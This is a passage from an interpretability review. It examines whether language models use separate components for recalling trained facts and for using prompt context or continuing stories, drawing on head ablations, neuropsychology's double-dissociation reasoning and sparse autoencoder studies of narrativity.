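A head that lowers the score of "Google" might do so because the statement is false, or it might suppress any answer that would repeat the prompt. The original study can't distinguish these explanations because the statements in its prompts were always false. *Tracing Facts or just Copies?* (Campregher, Chen and colleagues, 2025) repeated the experiments on the same two models and added prompts with true statements, such as "iPhone was developed by Apple. iPhone was developed by".

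The share of true answers fell steadily as the researchers strengthened these heads' attention. This should have done little harm here if the heads suppressed only falsehoods. In GPT-2 small, the share was below 90% when the attention was multiplied by five and below 70% when it was multiplied by ten. At ten, it was also below 70% in Pythia-6.9B, which mostly produced words such as "the" or "also" when it didn't give the true answer. Campregher and colleagues conclude that these heads suppress copying in general.

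They also found a problem with counting true answers as recalled facts. In 62.3% of the GPT-2 prompts, the true answer was part of the subject's name, as in "Apple A5 was developed by". When they multiplied the attention by ten, GPT-2 gave the true answer for 71% of these prompts but only 23% of the rest. Much of the apparent gain in factual recall may therefore have been copying from the subject's name. In Pythia-6.9B, where only 28.6% of the prompts contained the answer, the same kind of intervention still raised true answers on the remaining prompts modestly, from about 30% to about 40%.

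Further tests supported the basic effect. Changing random heads in the same layers of GPT-2 small had little effect at moderate strengths. Strengthening the suppressing heads still increased true answers when the two sentences had different structures. For example, when the first sentence had the form "Consider the iPhone. It was developed by Google" and the second kept its original wording, the share of prompts with true answers rose from about 22% to 77%. Campregher and colleagues suggest that the model tends to copy less when the structures differ.

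The reproduction supports the claim that a few heads strongly influence which answer wins, but not the claim that these heads serve trained knowledge. The researchers didn't repeat the experiment on the memory head in Pythia-1.4b, so the reproduction doesn't show what that head does. The geographical words in that head's weights don't show that it serves trained knowledge either, because the weights of head 18 in layer 20 of Pythia-6.9B, one of the three heads that suppress copying, also clearly favour words for places and languages.

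The percentages for the Pythia-1.4b head weakly suggest that it suppresses "London" rather than only fetching "Warsaw". Reversing the head raised prompt-based answers by about 60 points but lowered memorised answers by only 39, so some of the gain apparently came from responses that had contained neither city. Suppression of "London" would explain this directly. If the head only fetched "Warsaw", it is less clear why reversing it would help "London" in responses where the model wasn't answering "Warsaw".

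When Campregher and colleagues sorted the prompts by type of answer, two heads in Pythia-6.9B supported the true answer for some types and the false one for others. Their average effects over all prompts were 0.00 and 0.03, so a search based on averages would have missed them. Neither head can be labeled a memory head or an in-context head for every type of answer.

### In-context and parametric heads in larger models

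*The Atlas of In-Context Learning* (Kahardipraja, Achtibat and colleagues, 2025) looked for the two kinds of heads in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Mistral-7B-Instruct and Gemma-2-9B-it, all of which are trained to follow instructions. It compared open-book questions, where the prompt includes a passage, with closed-book questions, where the model must rely on what it learned in training. To sort the heads, it used open-book questions with a false answer in the passage, so a model that gave this answer must have taken it from the passage.

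They measured each head's contribution with a method that works backwards from the score of the answer and assigns each component a share of the credit, called relevance. A head's position on their scale is

$$D_h = \mathbb{E}_{\text{open}}\left[R_h(\text{prompt's answer})\right] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{closed}}\left[R_h(\text{stored answer})\right]$$

where $R_h$ is the head's relevance and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over questions. They labelled the 100 heads with the highest scores in-context heads and the 100 with the lowest scores parametric heads. Most heads, between 70% and 80% depending on the model, received neither label. The researchers counted only positive relevance, so the method isn't designed to find heads that work by suppressing an answer.

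In Llama, ablating 20 of the heads expected to matter for a task lowered performance by 14% to 64%, depending on the test, and ablating 100 lowered it by 44% to 69%. Ablating random heads had almost no effect. The researchers selected the heads using one set of questions, and ablating them also greatly lowered performance on a different set. Their selection method worked much better than one based on attention weights, since ablating 20 of their in-context heads lowered performance about as much as ablating 100 heads chosen by attention.

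Ablating parametric heads had little effect on open-book answers, and it slightly improved performance when the passage contradicted trained knowledge. Ablating in-context heads, however, also noticeably harmed closed-book answers. Kahardipraja and colleagues explain this by the fact that the question itself is part of the prompt. To answer "What has Mike Tyson worked as?" from trained knowledge, the model still has to identify that the question is about a job.

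They therefore divided the in-context heads further, by the tokens that received the relevance. Task heads draw on the words of the question, and their relevance peaks in the middle layers. Retrieval heads draw on the answer in the passage and matter most in later layers. To test these roles, the researchers used biographies of 4,255 people:

- For task heads, they saved the heads' outputs after a question such as "At which institution was he educated?" and inserted them into a run on another biography with no question. The model usually answered the missing question.
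- For parametric heads, they saved the outputs from a statement about one person and inserted them into a question about someone else. In one example, outputs from "Albert Einstein was born on" made the model say that Mike Tyson was a physicist.
- For retrieval heads, they put the title of a famous poem into a biography and increased the heads' attention to it. The model usually copied the title.

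The table gives each intervention's average recall score, which measures how much of the intended answer appeared in the response. The scores in brackets are for random heads.

| Heads | Llama 3.1 | Mistral | Gemma 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | 94.8 (18.0) | 88.5 (9.5) | 88.0 (7.5) |
| Parametric | 38.8 (6.7) | 44.0 (13.0) | 34.8 (6.8) |
| Retrieval | 93.5 (15.9) | 97.0 (8.6) | 87.4 (3.9) |

The roles of task and retrieval heads look well supported. The result for parametric heads is weaker, though still far above chance. In the Einstein example, a statement about his birth carried over his profession, which suggests that the heads' outputs can contain several attributes of a person at once. Earlier layers may already have retrieved these attributes, as with the subject heads in Pythia-2.8b, so the example doesn't show that the heads' own weights store them, although Kahardipraja and colleagues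 sometimes imply that they do.

In all three models, in-context heads are concentrated in the middle layers, with parametric heads before and after them. The researchers suggest that early parametric heads add knowledge about the people and things in the prompt, in-context heads combine it with the rest of the text, and later heads of both kinds extract the answer. If so, many answers would depend on both kinds of heads, whether the fact came from training or from the prompt.

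The activity of certain heads can show where an answer came from, even without two independent routes. Kahardipraja and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the outputs of the retrieval heads to tell whether the model was taking its answer from the passage or from trained knowledge. It scored between 94% and 98% on a measure where chance is 50%. The heads' attention also identified the source word in the passage between 84% and 97% of the time.

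### What the heads do with a novel

The studies so far used questions and short statements designed to bring out a particular behaviour. Oskin instead recorded what every head in Mistral-7B attended to at 102,400 token positions, in 2,048-token passages from four novels. He sorted the attention into twelve operations, such as reading the previous token, an earlier copy of the current token, or a content word at least 65 tokens back. He then found which operation took the largest share of each head's attention, leaving out sinks.

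For the median head, that share was 23%. About half of all non-sink attention went to the current token and those within 64 tokens of it, while content words further back received 18%. The classic induction operation accounted for less than 2%. On this evidence, nearly every head does several things, and a label such as "induction head" or "retrieval head" describes only part of what it does.

The 23% partly reflects how finely the census divides attention. For example, reading the previous token and reading the tokens two to eight places back count as different operations. When Oskin merged the twelve operations into four broader families, 191 heads were almost purely local. But 674 of the 1,024 still mixed local reading with reading from further back, so the mixture isn't just a result of using many categories.

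The census doesn't directly contradict the *Atlas*, because Kahardipraja and colleagues measured contributions to an answer, while Oskin mainly measured attention. A head may attend to a token and write very little from it. None of Oskin's twelve operations corresponds to knowledge from training. If a head reads "Needle" from 70 tokens back, the census records attention to a distant content word, whether the head copies the name or extracts the city. A head could also spread its attention widely in a novel and still have one main function when the model answers a question.

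The census does count against assuming that if a head contributes most to open-book answers, its function is to use the prompt. The *Atlas* ranks heads by the difference between two kinds of questions, and a head can rank highly while doing many other things in other texts.

Oskin did find a small group of heads with a more distinctive role. He selected 16 heads using half of the novels and tested them on the other half. When he swapped the halves, 13 of the selected heads were the same. All 13 are in layers 15 to 22. They read from an earlier occurrence of the current word, and the model often predicted the word that had followed it there. In one passage, the model completed "to pay the" with "coach", and the heads were reading from "to tell the coach" earlier in the same scene.

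A rule that copied from the places these heads attended to improved predictions of the model's next word by about 1.6 percentage points over a baseline built from word counts. The best rule that chose the earlier occurrence without using attention improved them by less than one point. When the heads were right and a rule that looked for the longest matching phrase was wrong, the occurrence they attended to shared no preceding word with the current text in about 80% of cases, so they must use something beyond matching phrases, perhaps the scene or the person under discussion. Oskin didn't ablate any heads in the census, so the results can't show whether Mistral also depends on these heads to recall a fact that isn't in the text.

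## What pattern of results would show two memory systems?

In the *Atlas of In-Context Learning*, ablating parametric heads had little effect on answers that a model could take from a passage, while ablating in-context heads harmed both those answers and answers recalled from training. This could mean that the parametric heads belong to a separate system for trained knowledge, or only that the questions with a passage were easier for a damaged model to answer.

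Neuropsychologists, who study the mind through the effects of brain damage, have debated this kind of inference since the 1950s. Their reasoning applies to transformers even though brain anatomy doesn't. Salehjahromi and colleagues recommend that the two fields exchange experimental logic rather than match parts of a model to parts of a brain.

### Why a single dissociation may only reflect difficulty

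In a single dissociation, damage harms one task and spares another. This can happen even if both tasks use the same system, because one may demand more of it. *Double Dissociation and Isolable Cognitive Processes* (Chater and Ganis, 1991) compares this to running and walking. Many people who can walk normally can hardly run, because running demands more of the same lungs and muscles. Similarly, if a patient can read common words but not rare ones, the rare words may just be harder.

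The same thing happens in artificial networks. Bullinaria (2005), in *Connectionist Neuropsychology*, trained a small network on items that followed a rule and on exceptions to it, and showed it some items of each type 20 times as often as others. All the items used the same hidden units. As he removed more and more connections at random, the items the network had learned first generally lasted longest, so frequent items outlasted rare ones and regular items outlasted exceptions.

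Training frequency can even reverse a result. Another researcher found that exceptions survived damage better than regular items in a network for English past tenses. Bullinaria points out that she had trained the network on the exceptions up to 15 times as often as on the regular items, and he reproduced her result by changing the frequencies in his own network. A study of language models that compares famous landmarks with unusual stories could have the same flaw, because "Space Needle" appears near "Seattle" many times in a model's training text.

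### Two lesions with opposite effects

A double dissociation adds a second lesion with the opposite effect. *Double Dissociation* (Davies, 2010) gives an example from research on human memory. After surgery on both temporal lobes, a patient known as HM could repeat six digits but couldn't form lasting memories of new events. Another patient, KF, could repeat only the first of two digits but learned new word pairs normally. KF's results counted against the view, held by many psychologists at the time, that information had to pass through short-term memory to reach long-term memory. The psychologist Tim Shallice recalls saying that such a patient was theoretically impossible.

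A double dissociation is stronger evidence because a difference in difficulty can't easily explain both patients. If long-term memory were merely the harder task, damage should never harm short-term memory alone. To make this exact, suppose that fact recall and story continuation depend on one shared resource, such as the number of working components. Let $r$ be the amount left after a lesion, and let $A(r)$ and $B(r)$ be the scores on the two tasks, which never fall as $r$ increases.

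1. Take any two lesions and label them so that $r_1 \le r_2$.
2. Then $A(r_1) \le A(r_2)$ and $B(r_1) \le B(r_2)$.
3. So the lesion that leaves less of the resource can't give a better score on either task.

If the model scores better on facts after one lesion and better on stories after the other, a single shared resource of this kind can't explain the results.

The proof compares two lesions on the same task. Comparing two tasks after the same lesion doesn't work, as these invented scores show:

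| Lesion | Resource left | Fact recall | Story continuation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100 | 100 |
| Mild | 70% | 95 | 70 |
| Severe | 20% | 5 | 20 |

The model is better at facts than at stories after the mild lesion and better at stories after the severe one. A single resource can explain this apparent double dissociation, because the severe lesion gives the lower score on both tasks. Fact recall holds up well under mild damage but collapses under severe damage.

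*Précis of From neuropsychology to mental structure* (Shallice, 1991) lists differences in resource demands among several possible artefacts and recommends "classical" dissociations, among others, to minimise them. In a classical dissociation, the score on the spared task stays within the normal range. Davies notes that even two opposite classical dissociations may not be enough, because the lesions may differ significantly on only one of the tasks. To guard against this, the lesion that impairs one task more should impair the other task less, with both differences larger than chance would produce.

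### When the resource helps one task and hurts the other

The proof also assumes that more of the resource never harms either task, which can be false in a transformer. Strengthening the two suppressing heads in GPT-2 small makes memorised answers more common, and ablating them makes such answers rarer. Strengthening therefore favours trained knowledge and ablation favours the prompt, although both interventions act on the same two heads.

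Dunn and Kirsner (1988), in *Discovering Functionally Independent Mental Processes*, point out that a single process can produce a double dissociation. They propose looking for a stronger pattern, the reversed association, in which the scores on two tasks move in the same direction in one comparison and in opposite directions in another. A single process can't produce both results if it always raises or always lowers the score on a given task. With the suppressing heads, for example, the two scores would always move in opposite directions.

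A reversed association still doesn't show that two processes are independent. Kadlec and van Rooij, in *Beyond Existence*, prove this with a counterexample in which the efficiency of one process is $p$ and that of the other is $-p^2$. A task that depends on their sum has the score

$$p - p^2,$$

which rises until $p = 0.5$ and then falls. Compare it with a task whose score is just $p$. As $p$ goes from 0.2 to 0.5, both scores rise, the first from 0.16 to 0.25. As $p$ goes from 0.5 to 0.9, the first falls to 0.09 while the second keeps rising. This is a reversed association, yet nobody could change one process without changing the other.

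### Ten heads without a boundary

Even when two lesions act on different components and reverse the order of the scores, the model may not contain two systems. Suppose ten heads all contribute to both fact recall and story continuation. Head 1 contributes 1 point to recall and 10 to continuation, head 2 contributes 2 and 9, and so on up to head 10, which contributes 10 and 1. The contributions to each task add up to 55 points.

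Ablating heads 9 and 10 reduces fact recall by 19/55 but story continuation by only 3/55. Ablating heads 1 and 2 does the reverse. These ablations pass the test in the proof, but there is no natural place to divide the heads into two groups, because each head's contribution to each task differs from the next head's by only 1/55.

For comparison, imagine a model with a real split, in which heads 1 to 5 contribute 11 points each to stories and nothing to facts, and heads 6 to 10 do the opposite:

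| Heads ablated | Gradual model: facts lost | Gradual model: stories lost | Split model: facts lost | Split model: stories lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 5% | 35% | 0% | 40% |
| 3 and 4 | 13% | 27% | 0% | 40% |
| 5 and 6 | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 7 and 8 | 27% | 13% | 40% | 0% |
| 9 and 10 | 35% | 5% | 40% | 0% |
| 6 to 10 | 73% | 27% | 100% | 0% |

The first and fifth rows alone would hardly distinguish the two models, especially if a 5% loss was within the measurement error. The models differ much more in the other rows, except the one for heads 5 and 6, which lie on either side of the boundary in the split model. The difference is clearest when heads 6 to 10 are ablated together, which lowers the score on stories by more than a quarter in the gradual model but not at all in the split model.

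Researchers therefore need to report the whole distribution of effects, not just the most selective lesions. In the gradual model, lesioning 8 of the 45 possible pairs of heads lowers performance by less than 10% on one task and more than 30% on the other. Mistral-7B has 1,024 heads, so a search for selective sets has far more combinations to choose from.

Juola and Plunkett (2000), in *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much*, describe a single-mechanism network that produced apparent double dissociations. They argue that these were the expected tails of a bell curve. Most lesions harmed the tasks in broadly similar ways, and a few at each end looked selective.

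### Does a double dissociation require modules?

*Double dissociation without modularity* (Plaut, 1995) gives the best-known example of opposite deficits in a network without separate modules. The network learned to pronounce 40 words by way of their meanings. Cutting connections between the spelling units and the next layer mainly impaired its reading of abstract words. Cutting connections to the "clean-up" units, which help the network settle on a precise meaning, mainly impaired its reading of concrete words. Concrete words had more features of meaning and relied more on the clean-up units.

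Neither set of connections was reserved for one type of word. Plaut also warns against relying on individual lesions, because lesions of the same size had different effects.

Bullinaria replies that the two sites contributed to the two types of word to different degrees, so the result is compatible with his view that a truly distributed network gives only single dissociations. For him, the remaining disagreement is over whether to call the two sites "modules". The reply is fair, but it also means that a double dissociation may show only that two parts matter to different degrees, which is not the kind of separation most people mean by two memory systems.

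Bullinaria also found that very small networks can produce misleading double dissociations. When a network has few hidden units, one unit can contribute more than the whole final score, with other units cancelling the excess, so removing that unit has large and erratic effects. These double dissociations became single ones when he used more units. Large language models can still have this problem, even though they have many more components. In Pythia-1.4b, reversing a single head changed most answers about capitals.

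Researchers could also miss a real division. Chater and Ganis systematically damaged a simple electrical system that had modules, and argued that double dissociations typically won't reveal the modules of such a system.

Davies concludes that a double dissociation does not prove that there are separate modules, but it can support some explanations over others, as KF's results did for theories of memory. The competing explanations include two systems with shared parts, one system in which every part serves both tasks unequally, and a continuum with no parts. To illustrate the continuum, he cites Shallice's example of two patients with blind spots in different places. Each can see where the other can't, but nobody would say they have lost different visual systems.

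### Criteria for a memory system

The psychologists Daniel Schacter and Endel Tulving proposed three criteria for memory systems in 1994, and selective damage is only part of one of them:

- A system should handle a large class of tasks, regardless of their specific content. A system for trained knowledge should matter for professions and dates as well as cities. The memory head in Pythia-1.4b doesn't meet this criterion on the existing evidence, because the intervention that worked for capitals failed on a wider range of facts.
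- Researchers should be able to list the system's properties, including the kind of information it handles, its rules of operation and its relation to other systems. In a transformer, one such property might be that recall improves with how often a fact appeared in training but not with how recently the prompt mentioned it.
- Dissociations should converge. Different tasks, materials and methods should all point to the same division.

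These criteria were written for people and animals, and they don't specify how much evidence is enough. But they show why one pair of successful ablations can't establish a memory system, since a set of heads might be essential for recalling landmarks in short English sentences and irrelevant to everything else the model has learned.

### Four kinds of evidence about a component

Before asking whether two sets of heads form separate systems, researchers need to know what each set does. Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, arranges the usual evidence as a ladder of four questions:

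1. Necessity: does ablating the component harm the task?
2. Readability: can a simple classifier identify the task from the component's output?
3. Repair: after ablation, does putting back the component's original output in the same prompt restore the answer?
4. Transfer: does its output make the model perform the original task when inserted into a prompt that asks for a different one?

Passing one test doesn't guarantee passing the next. Quirke's main example is arithmetic with clock times in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. He first selected five heads whose ablation harmed this task more than others:

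| Question | Result |
|---|---|
| Necessity | Ablating the five heads lowered the log-probability of the right answer by 1.875 nats, compared with at most 0.486 on other tasks |
| Readability | For Qwen's task families, classifiers using selected heads were 77–91% accurate at identifying the family |
| Repair | Restoring the leading head repaired 82% of the ablation damage when done at the prompt's tokens and 6% at the answer's tokens |
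| Transfer | Moving its output from an addition prompt to a subtraction prompt raised the addition prompt's answer by 1.209 |
| Control for transfer | Moving its output between prompts that asked for the same operation raised the source prompt's answer by 1.338 |

A nat is a unit of log-probability, and a fall of 1.875 nats makes the right answer about six and a half times less likely. The head seems to carry broad information about the prompt, even though the first three results suggest that it carries an instruction to add. Moving its output from an addition prompt to a subtraction prompt had a slightly smaller effect than moving it between two prompts with the same operation. If the output were an instruction to add, the effect should have been larger. Scores for wrong answers in the right format also rose.

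Quirke tested three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on five kinds of calculation. He ran the full transfer test on roughly 8 of the 15 combinations, and no head passed all four tests, though such heads may still exist. To check the method, he inserted a vector already known to represent a task into prompts that left the task open. The success rate rose from 27% to 80%, but the same vector had no effect when the prompt explicitly asked for the opposite. The method can therefore detect a transferable state in some conditions, but a failure to override an explicit instruction is hard to interpret.

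The same controls would be useful for memory heads. In the *Atlas*, inserting the parametric heads' outputs from a statement about Einstein's birth made a model call Mike Tyson a physicist. Comparing insertions from different statements about Einstein could show whether these heads select a particular fact or carry general information about him.

The ladder by itself provides little evidence of a functional split, because a head could pass all four tests for fact recall and be just as important for stories. Quirke screens for this at the first step by subtracting the largest loss on any other task from the loss on the target task. This guards against heads that matter equally for everything, but it can't distinguish a split from the gradual model with ten heads.

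### Different circuits for the same job

Researchers often compare two tasks by finding a circuit for each and measuring how much the circuits overlap. A small overlap looks like evidence for separate mechanisms. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) tested this inference in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* by keeping the task the same and changing only the words.

One study tested models on copying from earlier in the prompt. Given "A B C D" and later "A B C", the model must predict "D". The study sorted tokens into four bands by how often they occurred in the training data and added a mixed set as a control. It then used an automated method to find circuits in five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The method removes connections between components one at a time and keeps those whose removal makes a noticeable difference. Three runs for each token set and model produced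 75 circuits.

The circuits differed between frequency bands, and those for rare tokens were larger. But connections found only with rare tokens also helped with the other bands. If the differences reflected separate mechanisms, those connections should have helped mainly with rare tokens. In every model except the smallest, a core of connections shared by most bands achieved at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Repeating the search within one band also gave different circuits, so part of the variation came from the search.

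Bayat Makou and colleagues call this "phantom specialization". In their explanation, a model often has several usable routes, and small differences between inputs can determine which one the search keeps. The transfer tests could have missed very small advantages, and they didn't look for specialisation at particular token positions or within components. A smaller experiment on matching verbs to their subjects gave similar results.

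Many studies test a circuit while keeping every outgoing connection of its components, including connections that the search rejected. This raised apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the selected connections. A circuit that seems sufficient under this test may therefore rely on much of the rest of the model.

They also checked whether their method could detect a real division by training small transformers on an artificial task with two cues. One cue meant the model had to copy from the prompt, and the other meant it had to use a memorised pairing of tokens regardless of the prompt. In six trained models, direct ablations confirmed that the two rules relied on different groups of components. The circuits in those models differed both in their connections and in what they could do.

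This is probably the clearest evidence that a transformer can handle prompt information and trained knowledge with different components, and that existing methods can detect this division. But the artificial task required the model to ignore one source completely. Ordinary text rarely requires that, so we can't assume that large language models develop the same division.

### A test for facts and stories

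We can combine these lessons into a test of whether fact recall and story continuation rely on separate components. The prompts should separate the task from the style of writing, since the two usually go together. For example:

| Task | Plain wording | Story wording |
|---|---|---|
| Fact recall | The Space Needle is in the city of (Seattle) | Mara rode the lift down from the Space Needle and walked the streets of (Seattle) |
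| Story continuation | Event 1: a man lights a fuse and runs. Event 2: there is a loud (bang) | He lit the fuse and ran. A moment later, Mara heard a loud (bang) |

If ablating a set of heads worsens the model's predictions on both prompts in the right-hand column, the heads probably handle the style of stories. If it worsens predictions on both prompts in the top row, the heads are better candidates for fact recall. The story prompts have to be new, or the model might recite a memorized continuation. They also need one clearly expected next word, which makes the test more precise but leaves out much of what writing a story involves.

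The two tasks should be equally difficult and use prompts of similar length. Equal scores in the undamaged model aren't enough, because ablation can still lower them at different rates. Researchers should also ablate random components and choose prompts for which both scores fall at about the same rate.

Researchers then search for a set $F$ of components whose ablation mainly harms recall of facts and a set $S$ whose ablation mainly harms recall of stories. The search should cover MLP neurons as well as attention heads, since both contribute to recall. Researchers should repeat it several times and keep the components that appear in most runs. They then fix both sets and test them on new prompts with different landmarks, characters and plots, because testing on the prompts used for selection would make $F$ and $S$ look selective partly by chance.

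#### Both ablations and their controls

The main test is to ablate each set and measure both tasks. If $D_F(\text{facts})$ is the damage that ablating $F$ does to fact recall, the order of the lesions reverses when

$$D_F(\text{facts}) > D_S(\text{facts}) \quad \text{and} \quad D_S(\text{stories}) > D_F(\text{stories}).$$

This would rule out a single resource that helps both tasks, but the gradual model with ten heads also satisfies both inequalities. A split further requires each ablation to have no specific effect on the other task. For example, ablating $F$ should harm performance on stories no more than ablating random components does.

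The random components have to be as active as those in $F$ or $S$. Heads that attend mostly to sinks write very little, so ablating random heads may do little damage because many were inactive. Each control set should contain the same number of components as $F$ or $S$, from the same layers, with outputs of similar size. When researchers have only a few control sets, they should allow for the uncertainty in the controls' average and spread. Crawford, Garthwaite and Gray (2003), in *Wanted*, recommend tests based on the t-distribution for the similar problem of comparing one patient with a small group of healthy people.

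Claiming "no more harm than the controls" also requires enough data. A test on 20 stories could easily miss a moderate loss. Researchers should report the smallest loss they could reliably have detected, as Bayat Makou and colleagues do for their transfer tests.

#### Dose curves and backups

Researchers should weaken each set in steps, rather than ablating it only once, and plot the fact score against the story score. If one shared resource supports both tasks, all the points should lie on a single rising curve, whichever set they weaken. If $F$ and $S$ are separate, weakening $F$ should move the points along the fact axis and weakening $S$ should move them along the story axis. Psychologists call this kind of comparison state-trace analysis. *Disappearing dissociations in experimental psychology* (Stephens, Matzke and Hayes, 2019) uses it to test for multiple processes.

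Experiments on this scale are feasible. Yang, Newman-Norlund and colleagues (2026), in *Where Language Models Fail Like Aphasic Patients*, damaged a model that names pictures and compared its errors with those of 88 people with language disorders after a stroke. They damaged each of its 40 layers at ten noise levels, varied the share of affected units in ten steps, and repeated everything with 50 random seeds, for a total of about 37 million naming attempts. The results for individual pictures were almost identical between the two halves of the seeds, so the pattern didn't depend on a few unusual lesions.

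Because of self-repair, the researchers should also ablate $F$ and $S$ together. If the sets are separate, losing $S$ as well should make no difference to facts:

$$D_{F \cup S}(\text{facts}) \approx D_F(\text{facts})$$

The same should hold for stories with $F$ and $S$ swapped. If fact recall survives the loss of $F$ but fails when $S$ is also missing, then $S$ was acting as a backup and the systems aren't independent. Ablating $F$ together with random components instead of $S$ would show how much of the extra damage comes from ablating more of the model. Repeating the search after ablating $F$ would check whether other components have taken over fact recall.

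#### Reading the results

Finally, researchers should repeat the whole procedure on several model families. Neuropsychologists assume that all healthy people share the same basic mental architecture, which lets them combine evidence from patients like HM and KF. A similar assumption is doubtful for language models, since neurons for individual entities had much weaker effects in other model families than in Qwen.

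| Experiment | Result in favour of a split | Result against a split |
|---|---|---|
| Ablate $F$ and $S$ separately | Each harms its own task in both wordings and spares the other | Each harms both tasks, or the damage follows the wording |
| Ablate every component singly | Most effects fall into two distinct groups | Effects change gradually from one task to the other |
| Weaken $F$ in steps | Stories stay intact even when fact recall has failed | Stories get steadily worse |
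| Ablate $F$ and $S$ together | Each task loses no more than it lost from its own set alone | Each task loses much more |
| Move states from $F$ into new prompts | The intended fact appears more often than with matched controls | The controls have the same effect |
| Repeat on other models | The same division appears | The division appears in only one model |

If no ablation does much harm, the result is inconclusive, because the model may have backups that the researchers haven't found. A failed transfer is also weaker evidence against a split than damage to both tasks, for the reasons Quirke gives.

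Two memory systems can share some components. Both tasks need the model to recognise words and produce grammatical text, so a third set of components will almost certainly serve both. A split would show up if the model could still do the fact task without $S$ and the story task without $F$ while the shared components kept working. The stories also draw on trained knowledge, such as what happens after someone lights a fuse, so ablating $F$ should harm the story task too if $F$ handled all trained knowledge. Success on both tasks would therefore support a separate system for facts about particular people and places, not for everything the model learned in training.

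## Is there a separate mechanism for continuing a story?

To test for a split between facts and stories, researchers need to find components whose ablation impairs story continuation but not factual recall. *Language Models Have Interpretable Narrative Mechanisms* (Liu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) looks for components in GPT-2 Small, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B that matter more for stories than for other text. Its strongest results involve sparse autoencoder features, which are neither attention heads nor neurons.

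### Sparse autoencoder features

A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, so it can be hard to tell what an ablation has removed. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate network that researchers train to describe a model's internal states in units that are easier to interpret. It takes the residual stream $x$ at one token and reconstructs it approximately as a sum:

$$x \approx b + \sum_j z_j d_j$$

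Each $d_j$ is a fixed direction in the residual stream, called a feature, $z_j$ is how active that feature is at this token, and $b$ is a constant vector. The SAE has many more features than the residual stream has dimensions, but most are inactive at any given token. In Gemma-2-2B, each layer's SAE has about 16,000 features, and about 100 are active at a typical token.

To ablate a set of features $S$, Liu and colleagues subtracted their contributions from the original state:

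$$x_{\text{ablated}} = x - \sum_{j \in S} z_j d_j$$

Suppose a feature responds when a character acts, and its activity at the token "Mara" is 3. The ablation subtracts 3 times the feature's direction from the state at that token and leaves the rest of the state unchanged, including anything the SAE did not reconstruct.

### Components that respond to stories

Liu and colleagues began with narrativity, the degree to which a text has the properties of a story. They defined it as the average of three ratings from 1 to 5:

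- Agency is high if one or a few central characters act and experience things throughout the passage.
- Event sequencing is high if the passage presents events in a clear order, so that a reader could easily insert "then" between them.
- World building is high if the reader can imagine a coherent world in which the events happen.

The passages came from 18 genres, including fairy tales, novels, legal contracts and scientific abstracts. Three language models rated 13,530 of them, and people had rated another 394. The researchers averaged each component's activity over each passage in the larger set and kept every component whose average activity had a rank correlation of at least 0.5 with narrativity. A head's activity was the length of its output vector.

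They then ablated the selected components on the 394 passages that people had rated, and measured how much worse the model became at predicting the next token. They also ran a story completion test, in which the model reads four sentences and chooses between two endings. As a control, they ablated ten random sets of the same number of components.

| Components | Number ablated | Correlation of damage with narrativity | Change in English story completion, relative to random sets |
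|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma: heads | 3 | 0.13 | −0.3 points |
| Gemma: neurons | 3,470 | 0.65 | −1.3 points |
| Gemma: SAE features | 2,529 | 0.86 | −9.1 points |
| Llama: heads | 28 | 0.27 | −1.5 points |
| Llama: neurons | 4,157 | 0.65 | +0.3 points |
| Llama: SAE features | 1,211 | 0.84 | −6.4 points |

The correlation between damage and narrativity was close to zero for the random sets. In GPT-2 Small, the correlation was above 0.8 for neurons and features but about zero for the two selected heads. Liu and colleagues left GPT-2 Small out of the completion test because its scores were near chance.

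Attention may still matter a lot for stories, despite the weak results for heads. Three heads is a very small set, and the length of a head's output doesn't show what the head writes. A head that copies characters' names in a novel and companies' names in a contract could be equally active in both, and this search would then miss it. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their method may favour some types of component over others.

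### Effects on writing

Ablating the features also changed what the models wrote. Liu and colleagues gave Gemma and Llama 450 pairs of prompts that differed only in whether they asked for a story or an explanation, and two other language models rated the responses. Averaged over all the prompts, ablation lowered the agency score by 1.86 points in Gemma and 1.53 in Llama, compared with 0.36 and 0.06 for random features. When asked for a story about repairing a bicycle, the intact Llama described swerving into a pothole. With the agency features ablated, it wrote that repairing a bicycle "is a task that requires patience" and began to explain the first step.

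The ablation increased repetitive or nearly empty output from 2.1% to 12.7% of Gemma's texts and from 8.1% to 14.1% of Llama's. But the scores still fell by about as much when the researchers excluded prompts with such output, so it doesn't explain the drop.

They also sorted the features by whether their activity correlated most strongly with agency, events or world building, and ablated each group separately. For Llama's responses to story prompts, the scores changed as follows:

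| Features ablated | Number | Agency score | Event score | World score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agency | 416 | −2.38 | −2.02 | −1.57 |
| Events | 414 | −0.99 | −1.59 | −0.91 |
| World building | 381 | −0.45 | −0.64 | −0.44 |

Liu and colleagues describe this as partial alignment with the three dimensions, because ablating either the agency or the event features affected the matching score more than the other two. But ablating the agency features did more damage to all three scores, including the event score, than ablating the event features did. A single resource could therefore explain the results, so they provide little evidence that models represent characters and events separately.

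### Effects on other tasks

The researchers ran further tests on the features, including stories in other languages. CosmosQA asks about the unstated causes and effects of events in personal blog posts. OpenBookQA, with its elementary science questions, serves as the non-narrative control. The last three tests measure whether a model gives a higher probability to truthful or well-supported answers than to false or unsupported ones. All the changes are in percentage points relative to random ablation:

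| Test | Gemma-2-2B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Story completion, English | −9.1 | −6.4 |
| Story completion, Russian | −7.6 | −0.7 |
| Story completion, Chinese | −5.0 | +0.2 |
| Story completion, Hindi | −5.3 | −1.2 |
| CosmosQA | −2.8 | −1.6 |
| OpenBookQA | +2.6 | −0.3 |
| TruthfulQA | +2.8 | +2.5 |
| FaithDial | −2.0 | −0.7 |
| BEGIN | +0.5 | +0.5 |

In Gemma, features selected on English passages also mattered for stories in three other languages, so they probably don't respond only to English words. In Llama, the effect was limited to English. In each of the other languages, ablating Llama's 28 selected heads had a larger effect than ablating its features, but lowered scores by less than 3 points.

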